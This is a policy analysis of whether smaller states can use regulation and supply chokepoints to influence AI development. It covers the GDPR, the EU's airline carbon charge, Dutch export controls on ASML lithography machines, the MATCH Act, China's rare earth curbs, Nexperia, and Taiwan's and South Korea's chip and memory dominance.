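The GDPR spread more through other countries' laws than through companies' products. Graham Greenleaf, the legal scholar quoted above, counted about 120 countries with a data privacy law in early 2017 and 162 in early 2023. The increase of about 42 doesn't measure how many countries copied the GDPR, because it omits those that rewrote older laws to match it and includes some whose new laws borrow only a little from it. Many of the earlier 120 had already borrowed from the EU's 1995 data protection directive, so some of what looks like the GDPR's influence predates it.

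Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, describe four channels through which governments come to copy EU law:

- A government may use the law as a blueprint because it expects the text to be good and shares its aims.
- The EU may promote its approach in international bodies and treaties. In data protection it encouraged countries to join Convention 108, a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is a separate organisation from the EU.
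- Where large companies already follow the EU rule, a similar domestic law adds little to their costs.
- The EU may offer a reward for copying or attach a condition to trade.

The main reward under the GDPR is an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that a country's data protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Companies can then send personal data to that country without special contracts or approvals. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* cites a study in which such decisions raised digital trade by up to 14%. Japan already had a data protection law but had to add rules for data from Europe before it got its decision.

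ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes these laws, calls the process "regulatory imperialism". Meyers thinks governments copy EU laws mainly because they find them well made and suited to countries with different legal systems. ITIF's own examples count partly against its view, because India and Kenya passed GDPR-style laws but had no adequacy decision when ITIF wrote. They may have hoped for one, but that reward can't be the whole reason if countries copy the laws without getting it.

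Companies also influence what gets copied. Ylönen argues in *Reconceptualizing the Brussels Effect amidst the looming tech oligarchy* that firms have lobbied in other countries for laws that look like the GDPR but impose weaker duties. Timing matters too, because a parliament that copies a new EU law can't know how European courts and regulators will interpret it.

A more serious objection is that many governments copied the law without the means to enforce it. ITIF reports that Egypt passed its law in 2020 and still had no data protection authority in 2022. Kenya's authority had a resource gap of 76% under its plan for 2022 to 2025. Cape Verde's authority issued more than 1,300 permits for international data transfers in 2022 and no fines. India's new board would have to oversee roughly 600 million entities without any state-level offices. ITIF chose these cases to support its argument,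 and a year without fines could also mean that companies complied. Still, the cases show why counting statutes is a poor way to measure influence. Copying the size of a fine raises L, but if the regulator has no inspectors, q stays near zero and companies have little reason to change.

### Foreign airlines and the European carbon charge

From January 2012, EU law required airlines flying to or from a European airport to hand in a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide the flight emitted. This covered the whole journey, so an airline flying from San Francisco to London needed permits for its emissions over the United States, Canada and the Atlantic. US airlines had sued, but the EU's highest court upheld the law in December 2011, reasoning that it applied only to airlines that chose to use European airports.

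The EU seemed well placed to enforce it. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, point out that companies find it hard to evade a rule when they have large physical assets within the regulator's reach. Airliners that land in Europe are such assets. An airline faced a fine of 100 euros for each tonne of emissions it didn't hand in a permit for, and eventually a ban from European airports. Complying was cheap by comparison. Airlines got 85% of their permits free in the first year, and China's airline association estimated that the year would cost its members 800 million yuan in total, then about $125 million. By May 2012 more than 1,200 airlines had reported their emissions, and only ten had not, eight of them Chinese and two Indian.

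In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to take part in the scheme without official permission, and more than twenty countries met in Moscow to agree on possible countermeasures. In March the parent company of Airbus said China was holding up orders for 45 long-haul aircraft worth about $12 billion. Airbus, British Airways, Lufthansa and other European companies wrote to their governments to warn of a trade conflict. The US Congress worked on a bill that would let the transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply.

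On 12 November 2012 the European Commission proposed to "stop the clock" for flights between Europe and the rest of the world, officially to give the UN's aviation body, ICAO, time to agree on a global scheme. President Obama signed the American bill about two weeks later. The EU kept the charge for flights within Europe and extended the exemption for other flights several times. In 2016 ICAO members agreed on a scheme under which airlines offset growth in their emissions above a baseline rather than paying for all their emissions.

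In the bargaining condition, c < q × L, foreign governments could raise c, the cost of compliance, and lower q, the airline's estimate of the chance of a ban. The size of the European market affected only L, the loss from a ban. Suppose an airline would pay 10 million euros for permits and lose 200 million if Europe banned it. It complies as long as it puts the chance of a ban above 5%. If its own government then threatens to take away routes worth 300 million, c rises to 310 million, and the airline refuses even if it is certain of the ban. Retaliation also lowered q, because banning Chinese airlines would have put at risk aircraft orders worth about a hundred times the airlines' first-year bill, and everyone involved knew it.

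The United States never forbade its companies to comply with the GDPR, although the two sides argued for years about data transfers. One likely reason is that a company could comply by treating Europeans differently, whereas the airline charge applied in other countries' airspace and looked to them like a foreign tax. A European rule about how a chatbot answers European users resembles the GDPR. A company's home government is more likely to resist a European demand about how the company trains or uses a model inside California, which is closer to the airline charge.

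The answers to the previous section's five questions differ across the three cases. This section adapts the first question to rules unrelated to AI.

| Question | California's car limits | GDPR | Airline charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Car design, at first in some states and later nationwide | Some web tracking and user rights worldwide, and many countries' laws | Emissions costs on flights within Europe |
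| Through which channel? | Market access, multiplied by states that copied | Market access, plus easier data transfers as a reward | Market access |
| At what cost to the target? | Modest for exhaust equipment, high for electric quotas | Moderate, and easy to confine to Europe in part | Small until home governments forbade compliance |
| At what cost to the actor after escalation? | Three waivers lost, with four more under attack | Disputes over data transfers, but no ban on compliance | Aircraft orders at risk and a possible trade war |
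| Compared with what counterfactual? | Federal limits would probably have tightened later | Many countries had already followed the 1995 directive | ICAO might have agreed on a scheme later, or none |

### The rules that nobody studies

Researchers write more about rules that spread abroad than about rules that didn't, and this selection bias makes spread look more common than it is. Siegmann and Anderljung, for instance, chose data protection, product liability and product safety as their three case studies of the Brussels effect. Meyers counts over a hundred new EU digital laws in recent years, and few people outside Europe could name more than a handful. If ten of a hundred such laws changed companies' conduct abroad, the base rate would be 10%, but a reader who knew of eight successes and one failure would put it near 90%.

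Selection bias also distorts the explanation of why rules spread. A study that includes only rules that spread from large markets can't show that market size was the cause, because it leaves out rules from the same markets that failed. Siegmann and Anderljung partly correct for this by predicting that much of the EU's legislation on digital markets and online platforms would have no strong de facto effect. The airline charge is also useful because it failed, but it is a famous case, and ordinary failures leave less of a record. After leaving the EU, Britain created its own safety mark for products. Many companies saw no point in a separate assessment for a fairly small market, so the government had to keep accepting the European mark for most goods.

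A list of laws in force also leaves out threats that work before they are enacted. The American bill against the EU's airline charge helped make the EU retreat before the bill became law, so it would not have appeared on a list of statutes in force in early November 2012.

Better evidence comes from studies that choose their sample before they know the result. Peukert and colleagues did this by following a large set of websites instead of the few companies that had announced changes. A ministry could do something similar on a small scale by listing every technology rule that countries of its size passed in one decade, then asking the companies concerned what they changed in other countries. Most would probably say they changed nothing, and the exceptions would be worth studying.

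## The Netherlands and the machines that print advanced chips

The European Union and California pressure companies by threatening to close a market to them. The Netherlands can instead threaten to withhold equipment, because its government decides whether ASML may export the lithography machines that every maker of advanced chips needs. Dylan Rogers's *Challenges to Chokepoints* therefore treats ASML as the best case for a non-frontier state. If a chokepoint this strong brings little leverage, weaker ones will probably bring less.

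### How the machines work

A chip factory coats a silicon wafer with a chemical that hardens or softens under light. It projects a pattern onto the coating, washes away the soft parts and etches the wafer where the coating is gone. Then it repeats the process with the next pattern. A modern chip goes through more than 80 rounds, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

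Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer features. ASML's immersion machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and keep a layer of pure water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Chipmakers also name each generation of chips in nanometres, although these names no longer match the size of any part of the chip. Immersion machines can make chips from the 40-nanometre generation down to the 7-nanometre one, and EUV machines make those at 5 nanometres and below.

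EUV light is hard to produce and direct. A laser heats droplets of tin to about 220,000 degrees Celsius, 50,000 times a second, and the hot tin gives off the light. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss makes. One machine costs between $150 million and $400 million, and ASML builds about 70 a year.

A factory without EUV can still print fine features through multi-patterning, which means exposing the same layer two, three or four times in an immersion machine. Only the dozen or so most critical layers of a 7-nanometre chip need it, but every extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error.

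### Why nobody else makes them

ASML's monopoly grew out of American research. When Congress cut funding for EUV research in 1996, Intel set up a consortium to continue it. Tensions between the United States and Japan kept out ASML's rivals Nikon and Canon. ASML, which had its own programme with Zeiss, began working with the Americans in 1999 and received a licence to build the machines. In 2001 it bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, and became the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

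A new competitor to ASML would have to spend tens of billions of dollars on research and replace suppliers such as Zeiss. It would also lack the unwritten knowledge that ASML's engineers gain by working on the machines in customers' factories, such as how to rewire part of the light source. Canon has worked for years on stamping patterns onto the wafer instead of projecting them, but the stamps wear out too quickly. Nikon competes with ASML in immersion machines, but ASML ships about 90% of them.

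The cost formula used earlier gives an infinite cost when a buyer loses a monopoly supplier. Multi-patterning limits that cost. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is developing a 5-nanometre process without EUV. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that the process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's and that as few as 20% of the chips work. If the extra cost applies to each wafer and 80% of TSMC's chips work, a working chip costs SMIC almost six times as much as it costs TSMC. Chinese chipmakers have been willing to accept that, though few commercial chipmakers would.

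### The negotiations, 2022 to 2024

The Netherlands first restricted ASML in 2019 when, under heavy American pressure, it blocked the company's first sale of an EUV machine to China. Chinese chipmakers turned to immersion machines, which they could still buy.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American equipment for making advanced chips, then pressed its allies to do the same. American toolmakers lost sales, Lam Research most of all. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in November that the United States couldn't simply impose such changes, "because the Americans need us too". President Biden brought up immersion machines with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023. Later that month Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached a deal with the Dutch. Neither side published the deal, which Japan reportedly also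 joined.

The Dutch rules followed in June. They required a licence for immersion machines with an overlay error of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay is how precisely a machine lines up one pattern on top of the last, which matters greatly in multi-patterning. The rules covered ASML's three most advanced immersion models.

A licence requirement still allows exports that the government approves. In September 2023 the Dutch government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping to China until January. ASML reportedly sent 21 deep ultraviolet machines there in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023.

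In October 2023 the United States extended its export controls to slightly less precise machines, with overlay errors between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres. American export law normally covers a foreign product only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. For these machines, the United States lowered that share to zero if the buyer meant to make advanced chips, so a Dutch machine with even one American part needed an American licence.

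American officials also objected to the shipments that the Dutch had licensed. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded him personally. The size of the sales had surprised the Dutch government itself. In January 2024 it revoked licences for two of the three most advanced models. In September 2024 it began to require its own licences for the less precise machines too, and the American rule no longer applied to them.

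Even so, China bought 70% of ASML's immersion machines in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute says the slow Dutch response gave Chinese firms two years to stockpile equipment.

### What the officials remembered

Rogers interviewed senior former officials of both governments who took part in these talks, and published the results as a preview of a longer paper. He signs the preview only "Dylan", but what he says about himself matches the profile of Dylan Rogers in the Kennedy Trust's *Introducing our Kennedy Scholars for 2025-26*, which describes a Harvard scholar who had worked on policy at the UK's AI Security Institute.

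The interviews suggest that, without American pressure, the Netherlands would not have restricted immersion machines when it did. One former American official said the United States was "forcing them to". Because the two governments had different aims, their talks can show whether ASML helped the Dutch get what they wanted.

Some of the evidence suggests that it did. The United States restricted its own companies first, and Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, called this a "down payment" that showed allies it had "skin in the game". The restrictions also addressed a Dutch complaint that American equipment for depositing and etching materials was helping Chinese factories make up for their lack of EUV. The Dutch then got months to put the deal into effect, and ASML made large sales in the meantime. Even the American rule of October 2023 helped the Dutch government, which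 could tell China that the United States had left it no choice.

Rogers finds these signs weaker than they first appear. Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to slow Chinese chipmaking. The two sides had agreed the timetable for the Dutch rules in advance, so the Dutch did not win the delay by stalling. The Dutch revoked the licences soon after the Americans found out about them.

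Washington also chose not to use a stronger tool, its foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods made abroad with American technology or software even if the other government objects. One official described the rule as a "pistol on the table" during the talks, and another said that using it would have been very easy. When Rogers asked why they had not used it, the former American officials mostly cited the value of alliances, which Biden had promised to repair. Some had feared that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts, but none of the officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

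This finding is the study's strongest evidence because it concerns q, the target's estimate of the chance that a threat will be carried out. Suppose a year without new EUV machines would cost American companies $100 billion, but Washington puts the chance of a Dutch ban at one in a thousand. The threat would then be worth $100 million in a negotiation, less than the price of one EUV machine.

The finding still rests on a small number of interviews given after the fact. Former officials may not like to admit that a small ally worried the White House, and they could have left out that reason without denying it. Several of the Americans said they should have acted faster, but that may be hindsight after the surge in shipments. Because the January deal is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the Dutch broke a promise when they licensed those shipments or interpreted a vague text in their own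 favour. One former American official said only that the commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced".

The interviews show that the Dutch had some influence despite having little leverage. Officials on both sides credited Rutte's personal attention, close work with ASML, and a small team of Dutch experts who could argue the technical details. That team had time to argue because the Americans respected their allies. An administration that cared less about them could have ended the discussion by invoking the foreign direct product rule.

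### American parts in a Dutch machine

Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argue that if the US needs Dutch cooperation to keep ASML's machines out of China, Europe has leverage. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, accepts the reasoning but denies that Europe can use this leverage. Each EU member state decides its own export controls, so the US can deal with the Dutch government alone. ASML also earns less than 1% of its revenue in Europe, and its largest customer is TSMC in Taiwan.

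Both Casteels and Rogers think ASML depends on the United States more than the reverse, because so much of the machine is American. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego builds the EUV light source, and another in San Jose makes equipment that finds defects in wafers. ASML's largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. The company builds EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. The machines' electronics contain chips that American companies designed with American software. Each of these gives the United States a way to apply its export law to the whole machine.

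The United States still depends on ASML, even though ASML needs American parts. If Washington cut off the light source, ASML would stop building EUV machines, and TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors, would have nowhere else to buy them. Rogers calls a Dutch cut-off "mutually assured destruction at best", and an American one would also do great damage to the United States. But the United States can usually get its way with a much smaller measure that does it little harm, such as a licence requirement for sales to China. It can also escalate into finance or security, where the Netherlands has no comparable threat. One interviewee found it hard to see the Dutch winning a cycle of retaliation.

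Rogers concludes that a non-frontier state needs to meet three conditions before a chokepoint gives it usable leverage:

1. It controls something that the leading power can't easily replace.
2. Losing that supply would cost the leading power more than it would cost the state itself.
3. The state can withstand escalation, inside the supply chain or in other fields, for as long as the dispute matters.

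ASML clearly meets the first condition. The second is doubtful because, although the United States might lose more in total, the Dutch would be risking Europe's most valuable company, which spent 16 billion euros on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. The Netherlands fails the third condition against the United States. Rogers doesn't apply the conditions to China, where the result could differ because the Netherlands would have Washington's support.

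### What Chinese factories make with older machines

Dutch export controls affect AI only if they change how many AI chips Chinese factories can make. The ban on exporting EUV machines to China has had a large effect. The American Enterprise Institute puts China's output at 1 to 2% of the capacity of the American-led chip industry and attributes much of the gap to the ban.

Immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, have weakened the effect of denying China extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022 without any EUV machines. CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Chinese chipmakers are upgrading old ASML machines to make 7-nanometre chips. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of deep ultraviolet machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught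 between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and probably have more than 300 running. Huawei's Ascend processors, which are central to Chinese AI, depend on these machines.

China probably bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024, which the American Enterprise Institute roughly estimates could support several million 7-nanometre wafers. Each machine could make at most 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year, and multi-patterning takes 1.5 to 2 times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC needs with EUV. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer.

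If a wafer yielded only ten working dies, Huawei would need 160,000 wafers, a small fraction of that capacity. The capacity estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that the machines run constantly and make only advanced processors, but even a tenth of it would be enough for Huawei's target. This weakens the case for the think tank's own recommendation to stop new sales. China probably has enough immersion machines for its near-term plans, and shortages of high-bandwidth memory and packaging may limit it more.

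Servicing would be harder for China to replace. The machines need specialist maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that China's two main memory makers have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, but that without ASML's maintenance, the share of working chips in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Critics reply that Chinese engineers might respond to a servicing ban by taking the machines apart and copying them, which would speed up China's chip industry.

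### The MATCH Act

On 2 April 2026, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act. Instead of relying on persuasion, the bill would set a deadline of 150 days for toolmaking countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the same restrictions on China as the United States. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, even to a machine with only one American component. The original bill would have ended both sales of new advanced machines to China and servicing of those already there.

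ASML has a lot to lose in China, which provided 33% of its 32.7 billion euros of revenue in 2025, although the company expects only about 20% in 2026. Estimates of the possible loss range from $1–1.5 billion a year in servicing income to $9 billion in total Chinese sales. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that limits on sales would make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, thinks China will use ASML's machines to build a rival industry anyway and eventually push ASML out of the market.

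China could punish ASML for obeying the Act. In 2026 it adopted decrees threatening foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. It could also limit exports of raw materials, as it has already done with rare earths.

The Dutch government prefers to judge each licence separately, according to IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026). In November 2026 the foreign ministry called controls that reach into other countries "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). The government has lobbied against the bill, sending a trade delegation to Washington. In early December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH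 Act and ASML* (2026). Nothing suggests that he threatened to hold back any machines, which is consistent with what the former officials told Rogers.

The bill still gained support. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, lists the MATCH Act among them and writes that Scott's was the last approval needed. Negotiators had by then softened the servicing ban to let ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission. The change might save some of ASML's income, but it would leave the decision with the US government, which is what the Dutch object to most.

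By 8 December the bill's timing was in doubt again. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said it was too broad and might slip to 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington that week to argue against it. If the bill is delayed or narrowed, Dutch lobbying may be part of the reason, but American senators also had their own objections.

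### An estimate for the Netherlands

The Netherlands has very different amounts of influence over China's compute and over American developers.

| Question | China's compute | American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the AI trajectory would change? | The pace of Chinese developers, through the number of AI chips that Chinese factories can make | Pace, through the supply of new processors, probably years later |
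| Through which channel? | Control over supply, meaning licences for sales and servicing | Control over supply, by withholding EUV machines from TSMC and other chipmakers |
| At what cost to the target? | High without EUV, and potentially high without servicing | Very high if a ban lasted, but slowing down would also cost developers a great deal |
| At what cost to the actor after escalation? | Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales, and Chinese limits on raw materials | ASML's American parts and much of its business, with further losses in trade, finance and security |
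| Compared with what counterfactual? | Washington could impose much the same controls itself, so Dutch decisions mostly change the timing | No sign of any change so far, because the Dutch haven't tried |

Dutch decisions probably changed the timing of the controls on immersion machines by a few months to two years. Much of that influence gave China more compute, since the licences of September 2023 let through machines that Washington wanted to stop. A Dutch government that wanted to slow Chinese chipmaking could do most by restricting servicing before the United States forced it to. It would have American support and could exempt factories that make ordinary chips, but it would face Chinese retaliation.

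The Netherlands has almost no leverage over American developers for a demand as large as slowing down. If it blocked shipments of new EUV machines, TSMC's existing ones would keep running, so developers would face a shortage only as planned factories failed to open. The US government would have plenty of time to retaliate before then.

A request for information would burden the other side much less. ASML says it can account for every EUV machine it has installed through remote telemetry, the data the machines send back. It said this in July 2026 in response to the American commerce secretary, who had suggested that one might have reached China. If governments ever agreed to limit the production of AI chips, they would need to know where the most advanced factories were and whether they were running. The Netherlands could offer to help check that without threatening anyone, although the data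 would not show what a developer did with the chips.

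## When supplies were cut, and suppliers that have not tried

The Netherlands never carried out a threat against Washington, so its case doesn't show what happens when a state restricts a supply. China restricted supplies of rare earth metals and of simple chips from a Dutch company in 2025. Taiwan and South Korea control supplies that matter more to AI than either of these, but neither country has withheld them from an American developer.

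### China's rare earth controls

Rare earths are 17 metals that go into strong magnets, lasers and protective coatings. China refines about 90% of the world's supply (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven of the 17. One was yttrium, which coats the inside of the chambers where chipmakers etch wafers. Licences came slowly, and within two months Ford and Suzuki had stopped some car production.

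On 9 October China added five more metals to its export control list and claimed authority over goods made outside China. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a product if listed Chinese materials made up at least 0.1% of its value. For a lithography machine worth $200 million, that is $200,000 of material. Officials would decide case by case on exports for advanced logic chips, the densest flash memory, the equipment that makes either, and research on AI with possible military uses.

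The rule affected chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and equipment makers such as ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. Rare earths are a tiny share of these companies' spending, but the motors that position wafers are hard to build without rare earth magnets. ASML said it had enough stock for the near term.

Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met President Xi in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the October controls for a year, before most of them had taken effect. The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. It also suspended port fees on Chinese ships and cut a 20% tariff to 10%.

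The truce was still holding in early December 2026, but only through short extensions. China has extended its pause on new rare earth controls to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the American rule until the same date. China has also paused its curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony for American buyers until 27 January, Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports. The licences of April 2025 remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that rare earth shipments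 are still far below their earlier level. It quotes a former Chinese official who says Beijing now keeps its promises "step by step", which leaves Beijing something to withhold if Washington hardens its position.

China gained less from the truce than it might seem. The Affiliates Rule was about a month old when the United States suspended it, and the October controls were newer still, so the two sides were, in much of the bargain, returning to where they had been in September. The tariff cut was a real concession, but the truce didn't stop the United States from tightening its chip restrictions. A new American rule that further restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

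Still, China made the United States retreat on some measures, which the Netherlands has never tried to do. China could do this because it meets the third of Rogers's conditions, the ability to withstand escalation. It doesn't rely on the United States for its defence, and it can answer a tariff with one of its own. It earned less than half a billion dollars from exports of unprocessed rare earths in 2024, so withholding them cost it little. The United States also had fewer new threats to make, because it had already barred China from buying the best chips and chipmaking machines.

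### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes transistors and diodes that cost a few cents each and control the current in cars and appliances. These are not AI chips, and a shortage would probably not have slowed any frontier developer, but the case shows what happened to the Netherlands when a supply dispute did escalate.

Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, was on an American blacklist, and the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia at the end of September 2025. The Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, feared that Nexperia's technology and production would leave Europe. On 30 September he invoked a 1952 law that no minister had used before, which let him block or reverse the company's decisions. A Dutch court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Wingtech.

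On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain but sent about 70% of its products to China for cutting and packaging. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico and reduced output in the United States and Canada, and European manufacturers warned that they would run out of chips within weeks. A carmaker can buy a similar transistor elsewhere but must first test it, which can take months.

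After the Trump–Xi meeting, China began to allow exports of chips for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it, but the court's measures stayed in place. The bargain that restarted exports was mainly between the United States and China.

The Dutch government had authority over the head office, but every product had to pass through a later step under China's authority. A state that puts pressure on one stage of a supply chain should therefore check who controls the next. Chips designed in California and made in Taiwan also cross several borders before they reach a data centre.

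A year later the two halves of the company were in court. A Chinese court froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets, including stakes in Nexperia's Chinese units, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion in November 2026, alleging that they had built a competing supply chain in China. Wingtech rejects the claim. A Dutch court imposed new restrictions that month, with penalties of up to 300 million euros, and Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

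### How much depends on Taiwan and South Korea

TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). 蘇 (2026) reports in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* that Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, and that AI processors kept TSMC's advanced production lines full. These shares cover both old and new kinds of chip. Analysts commonly put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at about 90%.

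In high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix had 50% of revenue in the same quarter, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026). *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026) reports that a year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung's gain on SK Hynix hardly affects Seoul's leverage, because their combined share only rose from 79% to about 82%.

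The dependence formula turns these shares into a rise in cost. The assumed values of s, the ease of switching suppliers, are 1.5 in the first months of a cut-off, 3 in the medium run and 6 after about ten years.

| Supply cut off | Share that remains | Unit cost, s = 1.5 | Unit cost, s = 3 | Unit cost, s = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's most advanced chips | 10% | 100 times as high | 3.2 times | 1.6 times |
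| South Korea's high-bandwidth memory | 18% | 31 times | 2.4 times | 1.4 times |

With a hundredfold rise in cost, most buyers would in practice get nothing. The shortage would also arrive sooner than one caused by a ban on ASML's machines, because data centres need a steady flow of new processors. Developers would keep their existing compute but could add almost none once stocks ran out.

The Korean figure depends on how fast Micron could expand. High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, and Micron has 25% of the DRAM market, according to 李 in *三星2026年Q2夺回DRAM全球第一，市占39%重登王座*. Micron could switch some factories to high-bandwidth memory, though ordinary memory was also scarce in 2026. Seoul could prevent that by withholding all DRAM, of which Korean companies sell 65%. But this would hurt makers of phones, cars and laptops everywhere, and Seoul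 would face opposition from many more governments.

### What Taiwan has done with its position

On paper, Taiwan has more leverage over frontier developers than any other non-frontier state. But China claims the island, and the United States is Taiwan's main arms supplier and largest export market. At the November 2026 summit, Xi pressed Trump to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, and one analyst quoted by AsiaOne thinks the American position has already moved in China's favour. So Taiwan's government has little to gain by starting a dispute with Washington over AI safety.

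The United States can also direct TSMC without asking Taiwan's government, because the company's factories use American technology. In 2020 an American rule forced TSMC to stop making chips for Huawei. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for factories and packaging firms to handle advanced chips from designers that the US government hasn't approved, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TSMC's market share therefore gives the United States leverage over China, as ASML's does.

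Taiwan has used its position directly at least once. In September 2025, after South Africa told it to move its representative office out of the capital, Taiwan announced that exports of 47 chip-related products to South Africa would need approval. It suspended the measure two days later and said South Africa had asked for talks. That fits Liu and Yang's finding that leverage gets a state a hearing. South Africa is a small customer that could do little in return, so the case provides almost no evidence about how a threat against the United States would work.

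Taiwan has bargained more quietly with Washington. In autumn 2025 it refused an American proposal that half of the chips the United States needs be made in America. In January 2026 it accepted a deal in which its companies promised to invest $250 billion in America and Washington lowered tariffs on its goods. Its chip industry probably helped it get those terms. But its concessions included building factories in America, and Taipei can't shut the advanced factories in Arizona.

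*TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more openly in its October earnings call. That power helps TSMC in its own business, but the government would have to order the company to act against its best customers.

### What South Korea has done with its position

South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops, who help deter an attack from North Korea. Its memory makers also run large factories in China that need American equipment. In 2025 the United States replaced the companies' standing permission to import this equipment with yearly licences, which it could refuse to renew if South Korea restricted the supply of memory chips.

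The United States has made the clearest use so far of South Korea's chokepoint, high-bandwidth memory. In December 2024 it restricted sales of this memory to China, including memory made in Korea. South Korea made no public threat to withhold memory during its tariff dispute with the United States in 2025, and offered $350 billion of investment instead.

South Korea also held back in 2019, when Japan tightened exports to it of three chemicals used in making chips and displays, during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Seoul removed Japan from its list of trusted trading partners but did not cut off memory chips, which Japanese electronics companies needed. Such restraint may only mean that Korean governments valued their customers more than the concession they could have won, but an American developer would have reason to set q, its estimate of the chance of a cut-off, close to zero.

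### How use wears a chokepoint away

A cut-off hurts most at the start, and the high prices it causes make it profitable for other companies to build substitutes. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes how South Korea developed its own suppliers after Japan's restrictions. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, but Korean companies still remembered that their supply had been at risk.

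In 2010, during a dispute over islands, China held up rare earth shipments to Japan, which then bought about 90% of its supply from China. The Japanese government helped finance Lynas, an Australian producer, and brought China's share down to around 60%. If s is 3, a complete Chinese cut-off would have made rare earths 3.2 times as expensive for Japan before the change and 1.6 times after it.

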